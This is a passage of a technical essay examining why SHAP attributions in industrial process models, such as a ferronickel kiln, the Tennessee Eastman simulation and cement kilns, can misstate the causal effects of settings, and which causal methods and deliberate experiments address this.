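A small example shows how measurements can push a setting down the ranking. Suppose the calcine temperature is

$$T=840+10c+d,$$

where $c$ is the coal feed above or below its average and $d$ is the effect of the ore's condition, which the plant does not record. The two are independent and normally distributed. Coal feed has a standard deviation of 2 units, so it moves the temperature by about 20 °C, and $d$ has a standard deviation of 30 °C.

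A linear model with coal as its only input learns the correct coefficient of 10. In a linear model, a normally distributed input has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.8 times its coefficient times its standard deviation, which gives 16 °C for coal.

Now add a thermocouple that reads $m=T+e$, where the error $e$ has a standard deviation of 10 °C. The difference between the reading and the temperature expected from coal is $d+e$, and $d$ accounts for 900/(900 + 100), or 90%, of its variance. The best prediction is therefore

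$$\hat T=840+10c+0.9\,(m-840-10c)=840+c+0.9\,(m-840).$$

The coefficient of coal has fallen from 10 to 1, although nothing in the kiln has changed.

Suppose instead that the second input is the temperature of the kiln's hot zone, and that coal and ore condition affect the calcine only by changing that temperature. If the calcine leaves at the hot zone's temperature, the model can predict the calcine's temperature from the second input alone, and coal's coefficient falls to zero.

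| Inputs to the model | Mean absolute SHAP of coal (°C) | Mean absolute SHAP of the measurement (°C) | Real effect of one more unit of coal (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal only | 16 | – | +10 |
| Coal and outlet thermocouple | 1.6 | 27 | +10 |
| Coal and hot-zone temperature | 0 | 29 | +10 |

The hot-zone temperature lies between the setting and the outcome in the causal chain. Raising it would heat the calcine, so it can be a useful target, but the operator still has to know which setting will raise it. The thermocouple reading is a consequence of the outcome. If a technician recalibrated the thermocouple to read 20 °C higher, the prediction would rise by 18 °C, but the calcine would be no hotter. The two measurements have nearly equal SHAP scores, so a bar chart would not show this difference.

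Choosing the most accurate model makes the problem worse. The model with coal alone explains 31% of the variance in temperature, and adding the thermocouple raises this to 93%, but coal hardly matters in the more accurate model's SHAP ranking.

To estimate how coal feed affects temperature, the analyst should leave out variables that the coal feed affects and include those that might influence both the coal feed and the temperature, such as ore moisture. The more accurate model is still useful for estimating the temperature when a thermocouple fails.

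### Whether SHAP accounts for dependence

Mun and Yoo chose SHAP because their inputs are highly correlated. They reject the shuffling check because it ignores this dependence, and state that SHAP accounts for it. Yet in the same section they describe SHAP as "grounded in the independence of variables". They do not state which mode they ran, but neither default mode for trees solves the problem of correlated inputs, and marginal SHAP, like shuffling, creates impossible rows of data.

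Conditional SHAP accounts for dependence, but it would not recover the effect of coal either. In the hot-zone example, learning the coal feed first changes the expected temperature by $10c$, and learning it second changes nothing. Coal's conditional SHAP value is the average, $5c$, which gives a mean absolute SHAP of 8 °C. This is more than zero, but half of what coal contributed when it was the only input.

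Some of the dependence came from the data processing. Mun and Yoo filled gaps in the kiln's internal temperatures by regression, presumably on the other temperatures, which would make the columns more alike than the real temperatures were. Removing outliers had the opposite effect on the ore's chemical components, reducing a correlation from 0.8 to 0.2, close to the theoretical value. Any ranking based on these inputs would depend partly on such choices.

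### A delay of about 90 minutes

The paper gives the ore's travel time through the kiln as roughly 90 minutes in one passage and "a few hours" in another. With a 90-minute travel time, a row of data recorded at 11:30 pairs the ore entering at 11:30 with calcine from ore that entered at about 10:00. If an operator changes the coal mixed with the ore at 10:00, the next 90 rows show the new feed alongside calcine made from the old feed.

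This mismatch shrinks the SHAP values of the feed variables. Suppose the temperature changes by $b$ for each unit of an input $x$ that entered 90 minutes earlier:

$$T(t)=b\,x(t-90).$$

A linear model trained on same-minute rows can use only $x(t)$. If the correlation between $x$ now and $x$ 90 minutes ago is $\rho$, the best coefficient is $b\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, a mean absolute SHAP of 16 °C would fall to 4.8 °C. An outlet thermocouple has almost no delay, so its SHAP value barely falls. Same-minute data therefore favour measurements near the outlet over settings at the inlet, even before any credit is split between variables.

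The delay also differs between inputs. Gas from the burner passes through the kiln within seconds, but Yoo and colleagues put the kiln body's response time at about 40 minutes. Rotation speed changes the delay because ore moves through the kiln sooner when it turns faster. If travel time is inversely proportional to speed, turning the kiln 10% faster would shorten a 90-minute travel time to about 82 minutes.

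An analyst should shift each input by its own delay, estimated from a deliberate step change or from the lag at which the input correlates best with the outcome. The analyst should shift by clock time, before deleting any rows. In SNNC's cleaned data, where more than half the minutes are missing, shifting a column by 90 rows could move it by several hours instead of 90 minutes. Mun and Yoo say considering time delays is essential, but they don't describe shifting any inputs. Their unnamed derived variables may include some earlier values.

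The ranking also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. When Yoo and colleagues predicted NOx five minutes ahead, the main variables included discharge-end pressure and the burner's air ratio, which relate to NOx formation. At 40 minutes ahead, calcine temperature and kiln body temperature became the main variables because they relate to NOx removal. Accuracy in assigning NOx to one of four concentration bands fell from 75% to 61%. For calcine, an operator adjusting the feed needs a model that predicts about 90 minutes ahead. Its ranking could be very different from that of a model for the current minute, in which the outlet thermocouples have an obvious advantage.

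The delay also means the dataset is smaller than it looks. If the kiln's contents turn over every 90 minutes, the 115,619 one-minute rows cover only about 1,300 kiln-loads of ore.

### From 840 to 910 °C

Mun and Yoo write that from April 2024 SNNC implemented seven variables identified with SHAP (X10, X9, X15, X8, X14, X7 and X16). The average calcine temperature rose from 840 °C in 2023 to 910 °C by October 2024, and the electric furnace's electricity use per unit fell by 7.8%. Their abstract mentions burner fuel, reductant feed rate, combustion conditions and rotation speed, so some of the seven are probably settings. Operators cannot set a thermocouple reading directly, so any variable of that kind could only have served as a target. Mun and Yoo do not state which settings the operators changed or by how much, so another plant could not repeat the intervention.

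In the preprint, Moon and Yoo instead report a rise from 843 °C to 907 °C by April 2024, the month the plant began to use the seven variables. If that date is right, most of the rise came before the intervention or almost immediately after it. Both versions report an electricity saving of 7.8%, although the final temperature and its date differ, so it is unclear which months the saving covers.

The saving is physically plausible. Heating a tonne of calcine by one degree takes roughly 1.1 megajoules, so an extra 70 °C carries about 77 megajoules, or 21 kilowatt-hours, into the furnace. A typical ferronickel furnace uses about 460 kilowatt-hours per dry tonne of ore, so the extra heat would save 4–5% of its electricity. The rest of the saving may come from hotter calcine having lost more of its oxygen in the kiln, which would also reduce the electricity needed, or from other changes at the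 plant.

Neither version reports how much fuel the kiln used, so the energy needed for the extra heat is unknown. A typical kiln burns about 4,000 megajoules of fuel per dry tonne of ore. At typical rates of electricity use, a 7.8% cut in furnace electricity saves about 130 megajoules per tonne, so burning just over 3% more fuel would cancel the energy saving. Running the kiln hotter could still save money, because electricity usually costs more than coal per unit of energy. Mun and Yoo mention that Korean electricity prices had risen by 10.2%, which gave the plant a reason to run the kiln hotter regardless of the SHAP results.

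Ore quality is another possible explanation. Wei and Sheng (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Energy Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions in FeNi*, found that higher ore grade, better nickel recovery and hotter calcine all reduce energy use. If SNNC counts electricity per tonne of nickel, a rise in ore grade from 1.80% to 1.95% would by itself cut the figure by 7.7%, even if electricity per tonne of ore stayed the same. The SNNC paper gives no ore grades for the two periods.

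The ore supply was certainly disrupted. SNNC gets its ore from New Caledonia. Its supplier there, NMC, sent it 2.9 million tonnes in 2023, according to SMSP, the New Caledonian company that owns 51% of both firms. The Jakarta Post's *What New Caledonia riots mean for the nickel industry* reported in May 2024 that most of the territory's mines had stopped operating. SMSP's *FAQ* attributes a 30% drop in NMC's production to a 17-month blockage of its Nakety mine. SNNC may have used stockpiles or a different mix of ores. If it fed less ore to the kiln at the same burner setting, the calcine would probably have been hotter.

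The plant's products may have changed as well. SMSP's *Diversification into matte to remain competitive for SNNC* describes a plan to make 21,000 tonnes of nickel matte, a battery material, alongside 26,000 tonnes of ferronickel by 2024. If the plan went ahead, the furnace may have run differently. The thermocouples also last only a few months, so the readings from 2023 and October 2024 probably came from different ones, and a change in position or calibration could account for part of the 70 °C. The electricity figure avoids this problem because it does not depend on the thermocouples.

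The SHAP analysis may still have helped despite these other explanations, but without a control the reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from it. SNNC could not split a batch of ore as Hitachi ABB split its wafers, but according to SMSP the plant has had two production lines since 2013. If one line had adopted the new settings a few months before the other, the second line could have served as a control, provided both received similar ore. Alternating between old and new settings every few days on one line would also have worked, if the analyst discarded the data from the hours after each switch.

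### Separating the settings before giving advice

In 2025, researchers at Politecnico di Milano and RWTH Aachen University distinguished settings from measurements more carefully in a study of injection moulding. They used two weeks of data from a German factory to predict the weight of moulded parts. Before training the model, they labelled five inputs as settings (injection velocity, cooling time, set pressure, mould temperature and melt temperature) and six as process measurements, such as cycle time and maximum pressure.

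A random forest explained 98.9% of the variance in part weight, and SHAP ranked cycle time first. The researchers looked for influential settings rather than advising operators to change cycle time. They chose melt temperature, which ranked high overall, and set pressure, which contributed to the predictions for two parts with unusual weights. At SNNC, the same step would have separated the settings, rotation speed and coal feed, from the thermocouple and exhaust gas measurements before anyone announced the key factors.

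However, the Milan team made the selection after calculating SHAP values from a model that contained all 11 inputs. In the kiln example, the same procedure would still have given coal a score of 1.6 or zero, and coal might have been passed over. The same may have happened to cooling time. Cooling is part of the moulding cycle, so a longer cooling time usually lengthens the cycle, and SHAP could attribute the effect of cooling time to cycle time. Training a second model on the settings alone would have checked this.

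The team then added summary statistics for set pressure and melt temperature during production, such as their averages, trends and skewness (a measure of asymmetry). The explained variance rose to 99.7%, cycle time lost much of its importance, and the skewness of set pressure became the top input. This skewness is calculated from a setting, but operators can't adjust it directly. They would have to find out what makes the pressure trace asymmetric, and the study did not test whether correcting the asymmetry brings the weight back into range.

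## Tennessee Eastman process: feedback control and the gap between attribution and cause

Outsiders cannot check what heated SNNC's calcine, but in a simulated plant the cause of a fault is known, because whoever runs the simulation switches the fault on. The usual test plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a problem for control engineers. Automatic controllers move most of its valves, as they do in real plants, which makes a SHAP ranking much harder to interpret than in the carbon capture simulation, where the analyst set every input.

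### A chemical plant with 20 faults

According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), the plant makes two liquid products, G and H, from four gases. A condenser cools the reactor's output, a separator splits it into vapour and liquid, a compressor sends the vapour back to the reactor, and a stripper cleans the liquid.

*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) notes that the original simulator had no feedback controllers and was unstable, so researchers now use versions with controllers. A feedback controller compares a measurement, such as reactor temperature, with a target called the setpoint, and moves a valve to bring the measurement to that target.

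The 52 variables in the standard data are 41 measurements and 11 flows and valves that the controllers can move. The 20 faults include a change in cooling water temperature, a slow drift in the reaction and a sticking valve.

### What SHAP ranked highest

Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, trained three classifiers on these data to predict whether a row comes from a faulty or a normal run, not a continuous quantity such as yield. A SHAP value here is an input's share of the difference between one row's fault score and the average score. A high rank means the input helps the model tell faulty rows from normal ones.

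The best classifier, a neural network, had an accuracy of 87.2% with all 52 inputs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and normal rows it classified correctly, was 65.0%. Dos Santos and colleagues then ranked the inputs by SHAP and retrained on the top ten. Accuracy stayed at 87.2% and balanced accuracy rose to 71.1%, so SHAP worked well for discarding inputs.

The network is still a poor alarm. Its scores imply that about 95% of the test rows belonged to one class, which fits data with 20 faulty conditions and one normal one. If most rows were faulty, the network correctly classified 89% of the faulty rows but only about 53% of the normal ones, so nearly half of normal operation would set off the alarm. Labelling every row as faulty would be about 95% accurate. Dos Santos and colleagues describe normal rows as the majority, in which case the network would instead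 miss nearly half the faults.

The flows of cooling water to the condenser and liquid out of the stripper had the highest SHAP scores. The reactor's cooling water flow and the stripper's temperature were also influential. The study does not state which of the three classifiers the scores explain. It gives one ranking for all 20 faults together, so the ranking cannot identify the origin of any particular fault.

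### Five causal graphs

Dos Santos and colleagues then looked for causes by running five causal discovery algorithms on the ten selected inputs and the fault label. These algorithms use recorded data to try to recover a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

| Algorithm | Main links, as the study describes them |
|---|---|
| PC | Stripper outflow is the root, and affects the fault through the temperature of the reactor's cooling water outlet |
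| FCI | Condenser cooling flow and stripper outflow have a two-way link |
| RFCI | Cooling water outlet temperature directly precedes the fault, and the two cooling flows have two-way links |
| NOTEARS | Reactor cooling flow is the root, with a direct link to the fault (weight 0.8) |
| LiNGAM | Stripper temperature has the strongest direct influence on the fault (weight 0.93) |

They write that the graphs "align strikingly" with SHAP, since the cooling flows and stripper measurements are central in all five. But the algorithms' ten inputs had already been selected using SHAP, so none of the other 42 variables could have been central. An engineer looking for a cause would need to know which variable comes first and which one acts directly on the fault, and the graphs disagree on both.

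The links to the fault also point the wrong way. The fault is a switch in the simulator that nothing in the plant can turn on, and it changes the flows and temperatures, so every arrow at the fault label in a correct graph would lead away from it. The analyst could have given the algorithms this constraint in advance.

The two-way links are ambiguous as well. Dos Santos and colleagues interpret them as control loops, but a double-headed arrow in FCI's output normally stands for a hidden common cause. Either reading is plausible here, because an unmeasured fault would disturb both variables.

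### Why a controller's valve looks like a cause

In fault 4, the temperature of the water supplied to cool the reactor changes. *Root-KGD* (2024) points out that no recorded variable measures this temperature. If the water arrives warmer, the reactor begins to heat up, the controller opens the cooling valve, and the reactor temperature returns to its setpoint. The records then show that the valve moved and the reactor temperature hardly changed.

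The position of the cooling water valve is good evidence of the fault, so it is a reasonable input for a classifier to rely on. But the valve is limiting the damage, and an operator who closed it to its usual position would overheat the reactor. *Root-KGD*, which presents a fault diagnosis method, identifies the cooling water flow as the root cause variable. This directs an engineer to the right pipe, though the flow is a response to the fault.

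In fault 14 the same valve sticks, so this time the valve is the origin. Faults 5 and 15 are the equivalent pair for the condenser. A high SHAP score for a cooling flow could come from either kind of fault, but the valve needs repair only if it is sticking.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how thoroughly a controller can hide causes. In his simulation, the controlled quantity $P$ is the sum of the controller's output $O$ and a disturbance $D$, and the controller changes its output in proportion to the gap between the setpoint $R$ and $P$:

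$$P=O+D,\qquad \frac{dO}{dt}=k(R-P).$$

For a reactor, $P$ would be the temperature, $O$ the effect of the valve and $D$ the effect of the cooling water's temperature. With the setpoint held at zero, the correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |

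Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in this simulation as indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance affects the output only through $P$, yet $P$ correlates with neither the disturbance nor the output.

The near-zero correlation between $O$ and $P$ follows from the second equation. With $R=0$, $P$ is proportional to the rate of change of $O$. The integral of $O$ times its rate of change is the change in $O^2/2$, which is zero over any period that starts and ends with the same output. A high output is therefore rising as often as it is falling. The correlation stays near zero however long the simulation runs, so more data would not help.

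A model trained on such records would learn that the valve predicts the disturbance almost perfectly and that the temperature adds little to the prediction. In the carbon capture example, a variable at the cooler also scored near zero because something held it steady. This case is more extreme because the valve that holds the temperature steady gets the attribution instead.

### A valve with the wrong sign

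An unmeasured disturbance can even reverse the apparent effect of a valve. Suppose a disturbance $D$ raises a plant's losses $L$, and the controller responds by setting the valve opening $V$ equal to $D$. Opening the valve reduces losses:

$$L=2D-0.5V.$$

Because $V=D$ in every row, the records satisfy $L=1.5V$. A model whose only input is $V$ learns this relation and predicts losses without error. The valve's SHAP value is $1.5(V-\bar V)$, so predicted losses rise as the valve opens, although opening it by one unit lowers real losses by 0.5.

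Suppose the valve's average opening is 10 and today it stands at 14. Losses are 28 − 7 = 21, against an average of 15, and the valve's SHAP value is +6. An operator acting on this value would close the valve to 10 and expect losses to fall by 6, to 15. But the disturbance is still 14, so losses rise by 2, to 28 − 5 = 23.

None of the checks in the earlier sections would catch this. The model is perfectly accurate on held-out rows, marginal and conditional SHAP agree because there is only one input, and retraining gives the same result every time.

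Some independent movement of the valve helps, but less than one might hope. Let $V=D+e$, where $e$ comes from operators' own adjustments and has nothing to do with the disturbance. The model's coefficient becomes

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}-0.5.$$

This is 1.5 when $e$ is always zero and falls below zero only when the variance of $e$ exceeds three times the variance of the disturbance. A well-run controller leaves far less independent movement than that.

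### Interventions, confounders and mediators

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Causal analysts write $do(V=14)$ for setting the valve to 14, to distinguish it from finding rows in which the valve happened to be at 14. In the example, rows with an opening of 14 have losses of 21, but average losses would be 20 − 7 = 13 if someone fixed the valve at 14 regardless of the disturbance.

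The two figures differ because the disturbance is a confounder, affecting both the valve and the losses. The analyst can adjust for the disturbance by including it in the model, provided the plant records it and it is not perfectly correlated with the valve position.

A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. The hot-zone temperature was a mediator in the kiln, and including it hid the effect of coal.

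The valve column's causal role depends on the question, and for the effect of the disturbance it is a mediator. One more unit of disturbance raises losses by 2 directly and lowers them by 0.5 through the controller, for a total of 1.5. The model's coefficient of 1.5 is therefore the correct effect of the disturbance with the controller running. SHAP attributes this effect to the valve because the disturbance has no column of its own.

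### Causal versions of the Shapley calculation

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages each input's contribution only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, as the hot-rolled strip study does. This gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom. The method fills in absent inputs the same way conditional SHAP does.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the filling-in rule:

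$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The absent inputs take the values they would have if someone set the known inputs by hand, so inputs downstream of the known ones change and those upstream stay as they usually are.

To see the difference, suppose the plant now records the disturbance, and a little independent movement of the valve (small enough to ignore below) has let the model learn the correct formula, $2D-0.5V$. Both inputs stand at 14 and average 10. For the causal version:

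- with neither known, the expected prediction is 15;
- with the disturbance set to 14, the controller follows and the prediction is 21;
- with the valve set to 14, the disturbance stays at its average of 10 and the prediction is 13;
- with both set, the prediction is 21.

The valve adds −2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its causal Shapley value is −1.

| Version | Disturbance | Valve |
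|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | +8 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | +3 | +3 |
| Causal Shapley (Heskes) | +7 | −1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley (Frye) | +6 | 0 |

Opening the valve from 10 to 14 changes losses by −2, which is exactly what marginal SHAP attributes to it here. Causal SHAP gives the right sign but half the magnitude. Asymmetric SHAP attributes no effect to the valve because the controller was certain to open it once the disturbance arrived.

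For the kiln, the SHAP versions rank in the opposite order. When coal acts only through the hot-zone temperature, marginal SHAP assigns coal no effect, the causal version assigns it half of its effect of 10 °C per unit, and the asymmetric version assigns it the full 10 °C. None of these versions reliably gives the effect of changing a setting. If an analyst knows enough about the plant to use one of them, estimating that effect directly is usually simpler.

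### What these methods assume, and how they performed

Frye and colleagues' method requires only a partial order of the inputs, such as "ore moisture comes before coal feed". Heskes and colleagues' method also requires knowing whether the inputs in each unordered group move together because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. The distinction matters because setting one input by hand changes the others in its group only if they influence each other. *shapr* (2025) describes software that implements both methods and requires the user to supply this information.

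Both methods also take the model as given, so knowing how the inputs affect one another does not correct a model that misstates an input's effect on the outcome. If the disturbance is missing from the inputs and the model is $1.5V$, setting the valve to 14 in the formula still gives a prediction of 21 and an attribution of +6 to the valve.

Frye and colleagues tested their method on simulated college admissions, where they knew what influenced each decision. In one dataset, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the other, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. They placed department before gender so that gender's score would measure only what department could not explain. The score vanished in the first dataset but not in the second. However, the test used the correct order, and they warn that wrong causal information would cancel the method's benefits.

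Declaring a causal order between two variables can change their asymmetric Shapley values even when neither affects the other. In an example adapted from Heskes and colleagues, two pumps each run half the time, independently of each other, and a model predicts 1 when exactly one is running. In a row where the prediction is 1, each pump gets a SHAP value of 0.25. If the analyst declares the first pump upstream of the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The causal Shapley values stay at 0.25.

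Their demonstration uses bicycle rentals in Washington. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for an October day and 6,241 for a December day, both at about 13 °C. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal version also credited the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. This explanation is sensible, but with real data there is no known answer to check it against.

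*Causal SHAP* learns a graph with the PC algorithm and estimates the strength of each link by regression. It then fills in absent inputs according to the graph, multiplies each input's score by its estimated share of the total causal effect, and rescales the scores so they add up to the prediction. In simulated data where smoking and stress raised both cancer risk and coffee drinking, it gave coffee a score of zero, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95.

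Coffee's zero attribution is right about cancer but no longer describes the model, whose prediction does depend on coffee. If someone entered the wrong amount of coffee, the prediction would change and the explanation would not show why. On two real medical datasets, the method's improvement over the best rival was far smaller than the variation between runs. For bowel disease, the score was 0.8594 against 0.8589, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The test also measures how quickly predictions improve as the top-ranked inputs are added, not whether those inputs are causes.

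The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects the data, and the valve example violates this assumption. If the valve were the only input, the rescaling step would give it the full +6.

### Learning the causes from plant records

The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once certain others are known, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. This requires faithfulness, the condition that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. A good controller breaks this condition. In Kennaway's simulation, PC would detect no correlation between the disturbance and the controlled quantity, and would remove a link that exists.

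In *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, Ziletti (2026) tested how often eight such methods find the direct causes of an outcome, such as product quality, in 1,190 batch plants simulated under 119 sets of conditions. The "hard" plants below combine weak effects, strong confounding and causes that act only in pairs.

| Method | Direct cause named first, all plants | Hard plants | No cause named, hard plants |
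|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 13% | – |
| PC | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| Lagged correlation | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| Double machine learning | 67% | 19% | 67% |
| PCMCI+ | 78% | 41% | 31% |
| Granger causality | 79% | 48% | 31% |

PC did no better than chance on the hard plants. It does not use the order of events in time, and 55% of its wrong choices were consequences of the outcome. Granger causality and PCMCI+ do use time order, which helps explain their better results. Dos Santos and colleagues did not use it, but they name it as a possible improvement.

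Ziletti found that adding a controller by itself made little difference to the better methods. However, the benchmark excludes the controller's valve from the possible causes, on the grounds that engineers know which variable it is. It also leaves out the disturbance when the controller is on. The results therefore do not show whether a method would mistake the valve for a cause.

Results on Tennessee Eastman vary by method. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) found that several methods came close to the known graph, while two added many false links and another missed many true ones. In *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026), simple correlation did badly, as did transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past helps predict another.

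The known graph in such comparisons comes from people's knowledge of the system. *DMCD* (2026) notes that the standard 33-variable graph for Tennessee Eastman derives from the written description of the plant. *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (2023) provides data from a real installation, a neutron source in Sweden, whose causal graph is known because experts understand how the system works. A plant's engineers can usually draw much of the graph from the piping diagrams and the list of control loops, which is probably more reliable than learning it from the records.

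Even simple rules based on the plant's layout need checking. *A Knowledge-Informed Pretrained Model for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the rule that downstream equipment cannot affect upstream equipment. The rule is false for some variables in the Tennessee Eastman process, because vapour from the separator returns to the reactor. Controllers can also break the rule by adjusting upstream equipment in response to downstream measurements.

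### Double machine learning

Dillon and colleagues write that making correlations transparent "does not make them causal". When the confounders are on record, they suggest double machine learning, which estimates the effect of one variable at a time in three steps. For the valve, with $V=D+e$ and the disturbance recorded, the steps are:

1. Predict the valve opening from the disturbance. The part left over is $e$.
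2. Predict the losses from the disturbance. Since $L=1.5D-0.5e$, the part left over is $-0.5e$.
3. Regress the second remainder on the first. The slope is −0.5, the valve's true effect.

The first two steps can use any type of model, so the confounders can have nonlinear or interacting effects. The method relies entirely on $e$. If the controller followed the disturbance exactly, nothing would remain after the first step and the method could not produce an estimate.

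In Dillon and colleagues' simulated subscription business, double machine learning correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals (p = 0.85). But it estimated that larger discounts greatly reduced renewals, when they actually increased them slightly. The estimate was wrong because sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave, and the data had no measure of how much a customer needed the product. The sales staff were acting as a feedback controller, raising discounts at signs of trouble just as the process controller opens the valve.

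The analyst must also choose which other variables to adjust for. Dillon and colleagues advise adjusting when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can create a false effect, whereas adjusting for a mediator usually only hides or splits a real one. That advice may suit plants less well, since so many of their instruments measure things that the settings affect. For example, adjusting for the kiln's outlet thermocouple would hide most of coal's effect, and an engineer might give up on a useful setting.

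### Moving the valve on purpose

If the disturbance is not on record, the engineer can add small random moves to the valve and record them. These moves are the $e$ in the formula, and because they are random, they are independent of the disturbance. Regressing losses on $e$ alone therefore gives −0.5, even if the engineer doesn't know what the disturbance is.

The disturbance still adds noise, so the test takes time. If the moves have a tenth of the disturbance's standard deviation, the standard error of the estimate after $n$ independent readings is

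$$\frac{1.5}{0.1\sqrt n}=\frac{15}{\sqrt n}.$$

Reducing this to 0.25, half the size of the effect, takes 3,600 readings. Moves twice as large would need only 900.

A feedback controller will partly cancel the added moves, so the engineer should divide the change in losses by the change in valve opening that the moves actually produced. This is an instrumental variable estimate, one of the techniques that Dillon and colleagues suggest when a full experiment is impossible.

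Control engineers already use test signals of this kind to learn how a plant responds. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) applies one to the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant by switching the purge gas setpoint up and down by 0.2 in a random pattern while the controllers keep running. The study avoids disturbing the temperature because the reaction gives off so much heat that it could run out of control.

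## Cement and ore grinding: attributions in software that recommends settings

Software can use a model of how a plant responds to search for better settings and recommend them to the operator. SHAP can explain either the plant model or the recommendation. Two 2026 studies, one of cement kilns and one of an ore-grinding machine, show why the recommendation is easier to explain.

### Four cement plants

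Cement kilns, like the ferronickel kiln, form NOx in a very hot flame. Many plants then inject ammonia to remove some of the NOx, which is wasteful. In *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues (2026) looked for kiln settings that would form less NOx. They compared nine types of model on records from four plants, and XGBoost had the lowest error at every plant.

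| Plant | Period | Interval | Rows after cleaning | NOx error | Carbon monoxide error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 years | 1 minute | 277,079 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| South America | 2 years | 2 hours | 5,994 | 9.8% | – |
| Europe | 1 year | 1 hour | 1,620 | 18.3% | – |
| Asia | 3 months | 1 hour | 1,151 | – | 18.2% |

The North American plant also recorded carbon dioxide, which the model predicted to within 0.5%. Fayaz and colleagues attribute the differences between plants to the amount and detail of the data. That is plausible, but the plants also differ in kiln design and fuel. Retraining the model on the North American records, thinned to one row an hour, would distinguish between the two explanations.

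Adding the previous 20 minutes of data for every input cut the North American NOx error from 5.7% to 2.0%, but barely reduced the errors for the other two gases. Fayaz and colleagues conclude that NOx depends on how the kiln ran over the past several minutes, while carbon monoxide burns off quickly.

### SHAP on seven kiln variables

For the control software, Fayaz and colleagues trained a separate model of NOx at the North American plant with only seven inputs: primary air, cooling air, fan speed, calciner fuel, kiln fuel, kiln drive power and the pressure at the kiln inlet. This avoids the main problem at the ferronickel kiln, where SHAP could attribute the effects of the settings to thermocouple and exhaust gas readings. The model is only slightly less accurate, with the error rising from 5.7% to 7.4%.

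Two of the seven inputs are not quite settings. The kiln's control system adjusts the fan to hold the inlet pressure at a setpoint, and the drive's power depends on the material in the kiln as well as the kiln's speed. The seven-input model also leaves out the 20 minutes of history that had helped so much with NOx.

SHAP associated more calciner fuel and a faster fan with higher predicted NOx. Both variables also correlated positively with NOx in the records, and Fayaz and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the model is credible. The agreement shows that the model learned the correlations in its training data, but those correlations may not be causal.

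Calciner fuel is an example. The calciner is a separate chamber that heats the raw material before it enters the kiln. In a plant of this type, gas from the kiln passes the inlet sensor on its way to the calciner, so fuel burned in the calciner cannot add NOx to gas that the sensor has already measured. The production rate is a more likely link between calciner fuel and measured NOx. When the plant processes more raw material, operators burn more fuel in both places, and the extra kiln fuel can raise NOx at the sensor. The flow of raw material would then be a confounder, and it is not among the seven inputs.

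Fayaz and colleagues warn against interpreting their SHAP values as causal. They describe the values as statistical attributions that depend on how the plant ran in the past, and they mention feedback control of the kiln's draft as one complication.

### Rankings at different plants

A ranking that held at several plants would be more persuasive than one from a single kiln. The cement study compares prediction errors across all four plants but gives SHAP results only for the North American model, so it does not show whether the ranking holds at the others. Comparing the rankings would also be difficult, because the models had between 18 and 54 inputs and the plants burned different fuels.

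*Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares sites in a study of small, scattered power plants. Its models classify records as normal or anomalous. Running time per day was the top input, both for all sites together and for groups of sites. In the CatBoost models, the second- and third-ranked inputs varied.

Agreement of this kind shows that similar models learned similar patterns. It is weaker evidence about causes, because plants often share the same confounders and control loops. If operators at every cement plant raise calciner fuel along with production, calciner fuel could rank high at every plant without affecting NOx at the kiln inlet.

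### From predictions to recommended settings

The cement software starts from the kiln's recorded settings at one moment. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate settings and keeps the better ones, searches for a combination with lower predicted NOx. It can change each variable by at most 5%, and it cannot increase total fuel or change the raw material. It penalizes combinations that are unusual for the plant. Two more models then check that the output and quality of the clinker (the kiln's product) would stay within limits.

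SHAP plays no part in the search. Its role is to reassure engineers about the model that the search relies on.

In 3,761 trials that started from normal conditions, the predicted reduction in NOx averaged 34%. In 19 trials that started above 500 parts per million (ppm), it averaged 64%. Another 21 trials failed the output and quality checks, and in 158 the predicted NOx rose by an average of 18%. Including those 158 trials would lower the 34% average only to about 32%.

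Fayaz and colleagues state that the framework is not yet in use at an operating plant. No operator has tried its recommendations on a kiln, so every reduction is a model's projection.

The projections may be too favourable for a simple reason. If the starting figures are measurements and the final ones are predictions, some of the reduction could appear without any change in the settings. Suppose the kiln emits 600 ppm during a disturbance that the seven inputs do not capture, and the model predicts 450 ppm for the same settings. Comparing the measurement with the prediction gives a 25% "reduction" before the search has begun. The same effect would turn unusually low measurements into apparent increases, and all 158 trials with an increase started below 250 ppm. (The penalties could also cause increases by pushing the search away from the current settings.)

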